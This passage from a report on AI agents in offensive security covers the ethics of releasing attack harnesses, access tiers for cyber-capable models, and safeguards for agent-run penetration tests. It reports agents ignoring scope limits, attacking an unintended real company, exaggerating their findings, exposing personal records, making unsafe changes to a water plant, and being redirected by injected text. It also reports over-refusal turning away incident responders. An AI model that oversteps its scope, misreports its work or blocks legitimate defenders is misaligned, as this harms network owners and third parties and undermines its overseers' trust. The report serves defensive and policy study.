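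The same test of a real site is hard to reconcile with the paper's impact statement, according to which the team used sandboxed websites to avoid affecting real systems. Happe and Cito also questioned how the team had obtained approval for the test. An ethics statement should cover all the experiments in a paper, including those that are hardest to defend.

### Incalmo's five exploits

In the ethics statement of their January 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues wrote that Incalmo had only five exploits, "limiting the harm that it could cause in practice". With those exploits, models at least partly succeeded on nine of the ten test networks.

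The number of exploits is a poor measure of the harm an agent can do, because an attacker does not need a new exploit for every machine. At Equifax, attackers needed only one flaw in the dispute portal and some stored passwords to reach 48 other databases. Similarly, in several of Incalmo's test networks, each compromised machine held a login for another. Ready-made exploits are already available from collections such as Metasploit, so Incalmo mainly adds the ability to choose the steps of an attack and carry them out correctly.

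The researchers have a fair defence for publishing, since their test results overstate how well Incalmo would do on an unfamiliar network. The five exploits would achieve little against a company with none of the flaws in those tests. In their statement, the researchers also acknowledged that attackers could add more advanced capabilities.

But that acknowledgement undermines the reassurance, because the five exploits limit the harm only if people use Incalmo unmodified, and a criminal has no reason to do so. A statement more consistent with the results might have read: "Five exploits were enough to compromise most of our test networks. Incalmo would probably work on fewer real networks, but anyone who downloads it can add exploits."

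The later version of the paper has a fuller ethics statement. In it, Singer and colleagues consider the possible effects on model providers, other companies, policymakers, security vendors and society, and accept that criminals could use Incalmo. They justify the work by their belief that its benefits outweigh its harms. They notified the model providers before making Incalmo and its test networks public.

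This argument is more candid than the one about five exploits, but it still gives too little weight to what other people could add. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers present being easy to extend as one of Incalmo's strengths. They propose adding ways to attack previously unknown flaws and to avoid detection, and they expect that openly available models could eventually replace the commercial ones they used. Each of these changes could help honest red teams, which have to imitate real attackers, but would also make Incalmo more useful to a thief. An assessment of the release should consider these possible changes.

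Publishing the test networks can make later measurements less reliable, even if no criminal ever looks at them. Singer and colleagues note that model-makers may include the networks in their training data, and a future model could then score well by remembering the answers. They therefore suggest keeping some tests secret. This problem weakens the scientific argument for complete openness.

### "Not yet capable enough"

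In the 2025 audit, a fifth of the papers argued that their prototype was not sophisticated enough for real use. That can stop being true a year after publication, once somebody connects the harness to a newer model.

*LLMs as Hackers* tested whether models could turn an ordinary account on a machine into administrator control. Its ethics statement said that models people could run on their own computers were not yet good enough. Commercial models seemed capable, but they were expensive and had filters, which the statement admitted people could bypass. By 2026, Happe and colleagues were citing two studies of the same task, both co-written by Happe, as evidence that small models could achieve competitive results.

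The improvement can also be large. Happe and colleagues report that Cochise, Happe and Cito's harness, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with a newer generation of models. Suppose a team releases a prototype that succeeds in 4 percent of attempts and describes it as too weak to be dangerous. A sixteenfold improvement would raise its success rate to 64 percent without any change to the code.

The team could reply that its harness would hardly matter by then, because a model that strong would do well with almost any harness. This is often a good reply, and it fits the success of minimal harnesses such as Cochise. But it is an argument about marginal risk, and the team would have to show that people could already get an equally good harness. The reply is also less convincing for weaker models, which still benefit from an elaborate harness. Some of these are free to download and have no monitoring,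 so a criminal might most want to improve them.

Researchers who report that agents are weak at planning attacks can make the claim more useful by stating exactly which models they tested and when. Happe and colleagues recommend testing at least two models to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. If one model is much newer, the comparison also roughly indicates how soon the claim could become false. Academic review can take many months, so the team should repeat the test with the best available model before releasing the code.

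Today's success rate of 4 percent is a weak reason to release the harness if the team would not release it at 64 percent. The team can still publish the results and share the code with researchers it has vetted. It could make the code public later if the danger turned out to be small, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

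## Releasing a tool or model and choosing who gets access

A company can keep control of an agent or model by running it on its own machines and letting customers use it over the internet. Happe and colleagues call this structured access, a term they take from the researcher Toby Shevlane. The company can record what customers do, refuse some requests and close accounts, but these controls work only while no one else has a copy of the agent or model.

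### From open files to no release

The table lists the main options, from most to least open. Open source means a tool-maker publishes the code of a harness. Open weights means a model-maker publishes the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

| Form of release | Who gains | Who is shut out | Can the maker undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source or open weights | Anyone who can run the files, including criminals | Only people without the hardware or skill | No, because copies stay in use |
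| General service with safeguards | Anyone who pays, for ordinary work | Honest testers whose requests look like attacks | Yes, for future use |
| Vetted customers | Security professionals who pass the checks | People who can't prove who they are or what they do | Yes, one customer at a time |
| Closed group | A few chosen organisations and the users of their software | Nearly all other defenders | Yes, quickly |
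| No release | The maker, and anyone it tells about its findings | Everyone else | There is nothing to undo |

Even the release of a hosted service can't be undone completely. Closing an account does not return data that the customer has already stolen. A rival company may also have trained its own model on the service's answers, a practice known as distillation.

A company can open up a restricted release later but can't undo an open one, so it has reason to start with restrictions when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose an open release would do either $10 million of net good or $10 million of net harm a year, and the company thinks net good is 70 percent likely. Over two years, an immediate release has an expected value of $8 million. If the company can find out which is true by waiting six months, and then releases only if the effect is good, the expected value is $10.5 million. Waiting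 is better unless the company is more than 80 percent confident at the start that the release would do net good.

The example assumes that six months of restricted use would be enough to decide whether to widen access. A trial with a few large companies shows how useful a model is to defenders, but little about what criminals would do with it.

### How the security industry released earlier tools

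Security professionals have argued about publishing flaws and attack tools since the 1990s. Supporters of full disclosure published them because publicity forced vendors to fix the flaws. Vendors preferred coordinated disclosure.

Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, is openly available. A small company can check its machines with the same tool a criminal would use, and nobody could withdraw it now. Sellers of red-team software such as Cobalt Strike were more cautious and often checked buyers' backgrounds, but approved buyers still received a copy, which could leak. A company that hosts its AI model avoids this particular weakness because customers never receive a copy of the model.

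In 2013, governments tried a broader restriction through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which about 40 countries use to coordinate export controls. They added intrusion software to its list of controlled dual-use goods. According to Happe and colleagues, critics said this hindered routine work, such as sharing details of a flaw across borders or running an international programme that pays for bug reports. Researchers, large vendors and the platforms that run such programmes protested between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the member countries narrowed it to allow benign security work.

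Much of the trouble with earlier export rules came from defining the controlled software by what it could do, since defenders' software does many of the same things. Happe and colleagues conclude that any new export rule should explicitly exempt research, define its targets narrowly and be drafted with the help of security professionals.

### Three releases in 2026

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. On 7 April it announced access for 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also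 offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The best argument for this choice is that the benefits reach people outside the group. When Apple repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) states that some participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. One analyst at Booz Allen reviewed eight systems in 12 days, work that the consultancy estimates would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic and Booz Allen both benefit from impressive figures, and neither figure shows how many flaws were repaired.

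The argument is weaker for attack paths, which often depend on mistakes in one company's network. Software makers could not have protected Equifax's stored passwords or separated its databases. Equifax would have had to run an agent itself or hire somebody who could.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Happe and colleagues describe its capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos Preview. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop misuse and on a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber to make exceptions for defenders. By May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), there were three levels of access:

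- Ordinary customers used GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
- Vetted defenders got fewer refusals for work such as finding flaws and analysing malicious software, but OpenAI still blocked theft of credentials and attacks on other people's systems.
- A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration tests.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. Customers with the top level of access were therefore allowed to do more with the model, but it had little extra skill.

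Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) had already contrasted OpenAI's strategy with Anthropic's in mid-April. Both companies feared misuse, but OpenAI wanted to reach many more defenders. Once OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview could keep this level of skill from criminals only if OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 was the most open of the three. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and later published its weights, as TechInformed confirms. Kimi's safeguards had not stopped it from attacking a simulated network in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Stronger safeguards might not have helped for long, because people with a model's weights can remove its refusals.

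Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its annual revenue exceeds $20 million. Internal use is exempt from this condition, according to TechInformed. These terms protect Moonshot's business, but a criminal can ignore them and any ban on misuse.

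Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a personal computer. Happe and colleagues argue that hardware requirements confine most users to smaller and weaker open models. Hardware is less of an obstacle for people who can rent servers or pay a third party to run the model, and AISI's tests of the later Kimi K3.1 Pro show that a successful attack can be cheap.

### Access in December 2026

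By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both sold strong models to the public with safeguards, and relaxed the safeguards for customers they had checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 is only for customers in Anthropic's trusted-access programmes. Ordinary customers can use OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed every attack on AISI's hardest range, but only with the standard safeguards.

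The next table summarises the levels of access for vetted customers, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's published rules for Daybreak, the current name of its trusted-access scheme.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming |
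| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised tests and research on flaws |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | Finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes |

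Anyone who wants to run an attack-planning agent on these companies' least restricted models therefore needs Red Team Access, Daybreak Red or a higher level of access. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must document its employer's security programme and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Anthropic also requires background checks and secure logins.

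Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access in October. At the end of November, it opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud service for government work. OpenAI also introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. Anyone can still download Kimi K3.

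### Checking the customer instead of the request

Vetting users is useful because an honest tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests for help with an intrusion, 950 from honest testers and 50 from criminals. A filter that blocks 98 percent of such requests stops 49 of the criminals' requests but also 931 of the honest ones. Making the filter stricter or looser does not solve this, because it still has no information about who sent a request or whether the network's owner agreed to the intrusion.

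OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests for advanced offensive work with standard safeguards and 2 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent. A red team that had passed the checks for Blue would therefore have got almost no more help with this work than an anonymous customer. Both the filters around the model and its own learned refusals limited that help.

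Many defenders have complained of frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making safeguards both strong and precise is a major challenge. One compromise is to answer risky requests with a weaker model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, by passing some cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This gives honest users some help without giving attackers the stronger model's answers.

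Identity checks also make it harder to pose as an employee of a security firm. The espionage group that misused Claude in 2025 did this with little more than a false story. Under the new rules, it would need documents, a registered business and references, or someone else's account.

Stolen accounts are the harder problem, because each approved organisation adds accounts that an intruder could steal. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5 percent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 22 percent with 50 organisations, 63 percent with 200, and over 99 percent with 1,000. A company that wants to give many organisations access should therefore assume that an intruder will get in, and be able to detect and cut off a stolen account quickly.

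Both companies have tightened their rules accordingly. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer let Defense Access customers use long-lived access keys, which a thief can use for as long as they remain valid.

Monitoring also creates a security risk. Anthropic requires most customers in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The record of a successful penetration test shows how to break into the company tested, and a collection of these records from many companies would be an attractive target. Anthropic exempts some customers and plans to let eligible organisations keep the records on cloud infrastructure they control. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as Anthropic can still detect misuse when customers hold the records.

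### When safeguards turn away a victim

During the July attack, Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to work out what the intruders had done, but the model's cyber safeguards caused it to refuse requests, so they switched to an open-weight model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers in the test that led to the attack, so the agents breaking in had fewer restrictions than Opus.

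The refusals are understandable, because an investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct an intruder's commands, which can look much like preparing an attack. Anthropic now lists incident response among the uses of Defense Access and aims to decide on applications within two days. But the agents' attack on Hugging Face was over within three days, so a company that applied after discovering a similar intruder might not get an answer until the attack had ended.

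Companies can apply for access before they need help, and large ones probably should, but many others will not think of it until they have been robbed. Model-makers could give these victims provisional access within an hour, limited to analyzing records they upload. Thieves would try to get this access by posing as victims, but they would gain much less from it than from a service that attacks live machines.

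The case also supports keeping some capable open-weight models available. No company can switch off a copy that an investigator already has, and the investigator doesn't need the model that is best at planning attacks. This argument applies well to models that can read logs and explain code, but it is a much weaker reason to publish the weights of a model that can break into a well-protected network by itself.

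### Who decides which defenders get in

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By early June the company had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* covers the largest step in that expansion.

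This gives two AI companies considerable power over the security industry. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first Glasswing partners, so they could use Mythos Preview while competitors outside the programme were still asking for it. Axios also points out that selective access lets the AI companies make money from dangerous models while they consider selling shares to the public. A model-maker may honestly choose the organisations that protect the most people and still favour large customers, since large companies often protect the most people. Both companies now publish criteria for access, which helps with this problem. OpenAI also states that buying its products does not guarantee access.

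Formosa and colleagues warn, in their principle of justice, against unfairly preventing equal access. Excluding criminals is fair, but the current rules also exclude some honest people because they are new or work alone. An independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, however skilled. A small charity with no red team is unlikely to qualify either, so it has to hire a firm that does. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on customers' behalf if the firm's own staff review the results, but each service needs separate approval. OpenAI directs firms with outside customers to a partner programme.

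These rules could remove much of the benefit that cheap automated tests might bring to organisations that can't afford testers. A service that attacks only machines the customer has proved it controls would be an improvement. A charity could then test its own network without employing certified testers, and a thief who didn't control the target machines would gain little from an account.

The US government has also tried to control who gets access. According to Happe and colleagues, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan in April to give more companies access to Mythos. On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had announced three days earlier. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. An official told Axios that another company had claimed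 it could bypass the safeguards on Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release before it imposed the controls. This claim is a reason to investigate, but it does not show that anyone had used the model to rob a company.

Anthropic responded by disabling both models. After two weeks of negotiation, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The department later removed the controls from both models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government still has a role in admissions, because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials.

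There is a good argument for giving a government the power to stop a release, because the company earns money from it while strangers bear much of the harm. The June order was a poor way to do this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. The order also relied on nationality, which is a bad guide to intentions. It applied to a Canadian hospital's security team but not to an American thief. It repeated part of the Wassenaar mistake by obstructing legitimate work across borders.

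A release that can be undone also has a disadvantage for defenders. Under the order, security teams that had started to rely on Mythos 5 lost access for about two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in.

Defenders outside the United States have few alternatives. Happe and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In May 2026, models from American companies accounted for more than 52 percent of its use and models from Chinese companies for more than 35 percent. The figures leave out customers who go directly to a model-maker, so they are only a rough guide. Happe and colleagues suggest public funding for locally trained models and an international oversight body like the one for nuclear energy, but they concede that the political climate favours an arms race.

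Downloading a Chinese model protects a European company from sudden decisions in Washington, and Beijing cannot withdraw the copy. But Just Security, in an article arguing for restrictions on Chinese models, warns that these models are unusually easy to mislead with instructions hidden in the material they read. This matters for security work because an agent investigating an intrusion spends much of its time reading files that the attacker may have written.

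### What a head start is worth

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only until criminals can download one that is about as good. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". According to Anthropic co-founder Clark in *Import AI 465*, AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A later result fits that estimate, as AISI judged Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5 less than six months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

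Suppose an organisation installs software updates once a quarter. It will have at least one update day in four months and at least two in seven, but an update day helps only if the fix is ready by then.

If many such organisations have update days spread evenly over the quarter, and a fix becomes available t months after the restricted release, the share that installs it before an equally good open model appears is (lag − t)/3, limited to between 0 and 100 percent. Here, lag is the number of months between the restricted release and the open model.

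| Fix ready after | Protected if the lag is 4 months | Protected if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% |
| 2 months | 67% | 100% |
| 3 months | 33% | 100% |
| 4 months | 0% | 100% |
| 5 months | 0% | 67% |
| 6 months | 0% | 33% |

A vendor that takes the full 90 days Project Zero allows to fix a flaw leaves two-thirds of these organisations unprotected at the shorter lag, even if a member of the closed group finds the flaw on the first day. If finding it takes two months, no organisation is protected in time at the shorter lag, while two-thirds are still protected in time at the longer one.

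Faster repairs can protect as many organisations as longer restrictions on access. At a four-month lag, cutting the time to a fix from three months to one would protect every organisation in the example. If the vendor still took three months, the same result would require two more months of restriction, and the company that imposes the restriction cannot control when a rival publishes its weights. This is a strong reason to fund maintainers as well as vetting. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which is a useful step if much of it pays for repairs.

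Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones at planning whole attacks than at single tasks. On AISI's range The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure on Zero Energy also suggests a longer lag. Defenders may therefore have more time to prepare for agents that can attack well-protected networks.

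The head start could also shrink if criminals bypass the safeguards on a closed model, because they then wouldn't have to wait for an open one. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may also help rivals catch up. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Distillation seems unlikely to explain most of Kimi K3's ability, because Fable 5 was announced only five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared and was offline for at least two of those weeks. But a public service does give rivals far more answers to learn from than a release to a closed group.

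The calculation also covers only flaws that a vendor can fix with an update. Owners have to find other weaknesses, such as stored passwords and poorly separated databases, in their own networks. A restricted release gives most owners extra time but not the agent, so that time helps them only if they use it to find and fix these weaknesses by ordinary means or can hire an approved tester.

### From open tools to structured access

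Happe and Cito's advice has changed as agents have improved. In 2025 they favoured releasing harnesses openly. In 2026, writing with Jasmin Wachter, they still prefer open-weight models in general because defenders can access them and they are easier to inspect. But they advise anyone who makes a model with offensive capabilities to keep its weights closed, offer it through structured access and check customers thoroughly.

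The change came mostly because the researchers' own harness succeeded far more often with newer models, and because they concluded that tool-makers could not reliably keep an agent within bounds after someone plugged in a better model. They therefore see a case for proportionate restrictions, at least until defenders are better prepared or technical controls improve.

This only partly reverses the 2025 argument, which was mainly about harnesses, whereas the new advice is mainly about models. The two positions are consistent if most of an agent's skill comes from its model, because a simple harness is then fairly safe to publish and the model is the part worth guarding. Happe and Cito acted on this view when they released Cochise, their minimal harness, in 2026.

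The advice is hard to apply. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general ability to write code and reason, and Happe and colleagues note that the company had not trained it specifically for security. Anyone who makes a good enough programming model has probably also made one with offensive capabilities. The exception for models with such capabilities could therefore cover nearly all the strongest models, and the preference for open weights would then apply only to weaker ones. A workable rule needs a threshold, such as completing attacks on a protected range, and an independent tester.

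An access policy also needs a way to relax its restrictions. Once an open-weight model can do what a closed one does, turning honest testers away from the closed one deprives them of a good tool and protects hardly anyone. OpenAI already does something similar by giving Daybreak Blue customers fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while requiring Daybreak Red for the same treatment on GPT-6.2 Astra. Model-makers could publicly commit to this and review each model's restrictions whenever independent tests show that an open-weight model has caught up. They could then admit more testers without publishing the weights, so they could still withdraw access if the tests turned out to be wrong.

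## Using an agent on a live network with consent and human approval

A tester who has passed a model-maker's checks still needs the network owner's permission. The operator, who starts the agent, then has to turn that permission into limits the agent will keep to. Mistakes matter more on a live network than on a simulated one because they can interrupt a business or expose its customers' records.

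### Whose permission the operator needs

The operator first needs the network owner's written consent. A working password does not replace that consent, and neither do good intentions, as Randal Schwartz found at Intel. XBOW's *Ethical Considerations in AI-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), a policy guide from a company that sells these tests, recommends that the consent document list the approved targets, test accounts, testing hours, forbidden actions and excluded third parties.

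A company can consent to attacks only on systems it has authority over, and most company networks connect to other organisations' systems. A company and its payroll supplier may have logins to each other's networks. A cloud provider may run the company's databases on hardware shared with other customers. The company can usually let a tester attack its own accounts on that service, within the provider's terms, but it can't authorise an attack on the service itself, which might slow the service for other customers or expose their data.

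This matters more with an agent because, as XBOW notes, it may follow a path that nobody expected when they agreed on the scope of the test. If that path includes a supplier's login, the agent may use that login like any other.

Richard Hanstock, a barrister who specialises in cybersecurity, points out that the contract between a testing firm and its customer cannot bind third parties whose systems the agent touches. The operator therefore has to get each supplier's permission or keep the agent off that supplier's machines.

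Consent is harder to get from the people whose data is on the network. Equifax could have authorised a test of its databases, but it could hardly have asked 148 million people for permission to read their records. Such a test can still be justified, because those people benefit if it leads to repairs, but only if the tester exposes as little of their data as possible. A tester who shows that a database is open by reading one invented record does them almost no harm, while copying the whole database creates another copy that somebody could steal.

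An owner's valid consent may not cover everything an agent does. Hanstock explains that the offence under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends on whether the person who causes a computer to do something has authority to do so. No reported UK case settles whether a customer's permission to a testing firm extends to steps that the firm's agent chose for itself. The law is even less clear if the firm uses another company's agent and has no right to pass the permission on.

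Some firms now write contracts stating that the permission covers autonomous activity. No court has tested these clauses, but they are still ethically useful because a customer who signs one should at least know that software will choose the steps.

### Putting the limits in writing

Hanstock argues that testing contracts have dealt with most of the risks of an agent-run test for three decades, and that the main change is in how testers control those risks. Human testers use their judgement to slow down when a server shows signs of overload and to decide when to stop pursuing a weakness. An agent needs a limit on how fast it sends requests and a coded rule that ends the attempt once it has confirmed the weakness.

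These limits belong in the rules of engagement, the written terms of a test. But an agent may break a rule even when its instructions include it. Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* separates behavioural controls, which are instructions to the model, such as to stay within scope, from structural controls, which work outside the model. For example, a filter that blocks traffic to every address not on an approved list is a structural control, and it works regardless of the model's output.

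Sprocket sells penetration tests, and its framework states its own policy. The company acknowledges that there has been no independent validation across several vendors. The distinction is still sound, and Anthropic's experiments support it, since Claude Mythos 5 often disregarded a reminder about scope after a few more turns. A filter might also have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

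Filters also have weaknesses, because a cloud provider can give an address to a new customer and one server can host several companies' websites. The operator therefore has to keep checking who owns the systems at each address. Instructions are still needed for limits that are hard to express in code, such as how much evidence is enough.

The operator also has to decide what the agent must never do. A checklist from the Cloud Security Alliance calls for blocking all destructive commands in a way that nobody can bypass. Such a block is necessary, but an agent can also do damage with actions that look harmless, such as trying so many passwords that it locks out the staff. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also excludes actions that nobody thought to forbid.

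The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, requires a list of permitted actions, enforced outside the model. According to OWASP's overview, *APTS*, the standard has 173 requirements in three tiers, with 72 in the basic tier. No body certifies compliance, and a company may assess itself, so a buyer should ask who did the assessment.

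Buyers can get more independent assurance from CREST, which accredits security companies and has introduced a standard for penetration tests that use AI. Security Arsenal's *CREST AI-Enabled Penetration Testing Accreditation* (2026) reports that the first ten providers had joined the programme by September.

### Do agents stay within the rules?

Many studies measure whether agents can break in, but fewer measure whether they do it carefully. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* describes a small pilot for a Stanford course. Four models, mostly small ones, received rules of engagement and each spent 30 minutes on two simulated targets: a business website with sensitive user records and the control system of a water-treatment plant.

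Ho measured how many of the known weaknesses each model reported. Every 20 seconds, an automatic check tested whether the target still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Ho also counted how often each model exposed personal records, viewed pages containing login details, and made unsafe changes to the plant.

| Model | Target | Weaknesses found | Checks passed | Other harm recorded |
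|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Website | 8 of 11 | 100% | 21,619 record exposures, 33 views of login details |
| Claude Haiku | Website | 7 of 11 | 65% | 4,659 record exposures, 28 views of login details |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Water plant | 2 of 10 | 100% | None |
| Claude Haiku | Water plant | 8 of 10 | 17% | 1 unsafe change |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Both | 1 of 21 | 100% | None |
| Qwen3 235B | Both | 2 of 21 | 100% | None |

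The three runs that found the most weaknesses were also the only ones that caused recorded harm. Gemini and Qwen caused none, but they found so few weaknesses that this is weak evidence of restraint. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept the website working throughout, so a test that checked only for interruptions would have rated it perfectly safe. The exposure figures include repeated views of the same records, but 21,619 exposures is still far more than anyone needs to prove eight weaknesses.

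Each model in the pilot ran only once on each target, so a model's habits cannot be separated from chance. The plant passed 79 percent of its checks on average, but that average includes three perfect runs and one very bad one. Ho's combined safety scores are less informative than the counts, because the five runs with no recorded harm score 0.69 for risk management when a harmless run should score 1. Ho rightly warns against treating the results as a ranking. The models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might be more careful or do more damage in the same half-hour.

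Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* describes a study on the live network of Stanford's computer science department. Ten professional testers started with the access an ordinary student would have, and an agent called ARTEMIS came second overall. Ho says the study discusses scope limits and live monitoring, but Ho's pilot is unusual in scoring safety separately from skill.

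An operator can avoid some of these risks by attacking a replica. Anthropic says the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a physical model of a water-treatment plant. The laboratory could change the defences and repeat an attack to see whether the change had worked. A replica may lack the real plant's configuration mistakes, but it is the better place to start when the equipment can hurt people.

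### Who can stop the test

In Ho's pilot, the water plant failed about five out of six checks while Claude Haiku was attacking it. A rule to stop after three failed checks in a row would have ended the attack within about a minute of a lasting fault. OWASP requires this kind of automatic halt and a manual kill switch. Neither would necessarily return the chemicals to a safe level, so the plant's staff would have to be ready to take over.

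The operator and the network owner should each be able to stop the agent at any time without the other's agreement. If the test interrupts service, the owner suffers most of the harm and may notice it first. The operator can't give suppliers a stop switch for every test of a customer's network, but it can give them a phone number that somebody will answer.

A person on call needs a rule to follow, as OpenAI found when its staff let a suspicious test continue in June 2026. The rules of engagement should specify which events stop the test automatically and who may restart it. If the agent asks for a decision and nobody replies in time, it should wait.

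Security staff also need to recognise the agent. Hanstock warns that a criminal could impersonate an authorised testing agent and attack while the customer believes the test is under way. The voice or the invoice would alert people to a stranger posing as a human tester, but they deal with an agent through a dashboard, which doesn't give them those clues.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance on AI agents in general from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends giving each agent a cryptographically verifiable identity and logins that soon expire, as CyberScoop reports. These measures would let the owner's staff tell the tester's agent from an intruder's.

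### What to log and who cleans up

Hanstock notes that human testers know what they created during a test, but somebody has to reconstruct an agent's work afterwards from logs that the agent itself produced. A firm may also have 20 agents working at once, some of which exist for only seconds. The log should therefore record which agent took each action, when, on which machine, with what result and on whose authority.

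OWASP requires the operator to keep this log where the agent cannot reach it. An agent's own summary is a poor replacement because it may be inaccurate. During the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude exaggerated some of its findings. The owner also needs the original evidence to make repairs, because the agent may take a different route on a second run. Hanstock observes that a report whose steps nobody can reproduce is weaker evidence for repairs and insurance claims.

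A detailed log can put personal data at risk. Ho's exposure counts include personal data that ended up in the agents' transcripts. If the same thing happened on a live network with a hosted model, the records would also pass through the model provider's servers, creating a new risk for the people whose data the test was meant to protect.

Before the test, the operator should find out what the provider keeps and for how long, and arrange to remove passwords and personal details from the log automatically. The owner should also ask whether the testing firm trains its agent on what it finds. Hanstock raises the possibility that an agent could learn from one client's weaknesses and then test a competitor.

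Sprocket says the OWASP standard doesn't cover outsiders' data that an agent finds by accident. The standard may partly cover it, because it has requirements for handling sensitive evidence and protecting live databases. But Sprocket is right that keeping customers' data separate doesn't settle what should happen to a stranger's medical record.

The operator is responsible for undoing the changes its agent made, which includes removing the accounts and files the agent created and restoring any settings it altered. OWASP requires a check of the systems afterwards. The owner should confirm the result, because anything left behind could help an intruder.

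### What human approval can prevent

Keeping a human in the loop means that a person must approve some or all of the agent's actions before it takes them. This can prevent accidents when the operator is honest. For example, if the agent is about to enter a supplier's server, the reviewer can recognise the name and refuse. The reviewer may also notice that text on a website has tricked the agent into changing its target.

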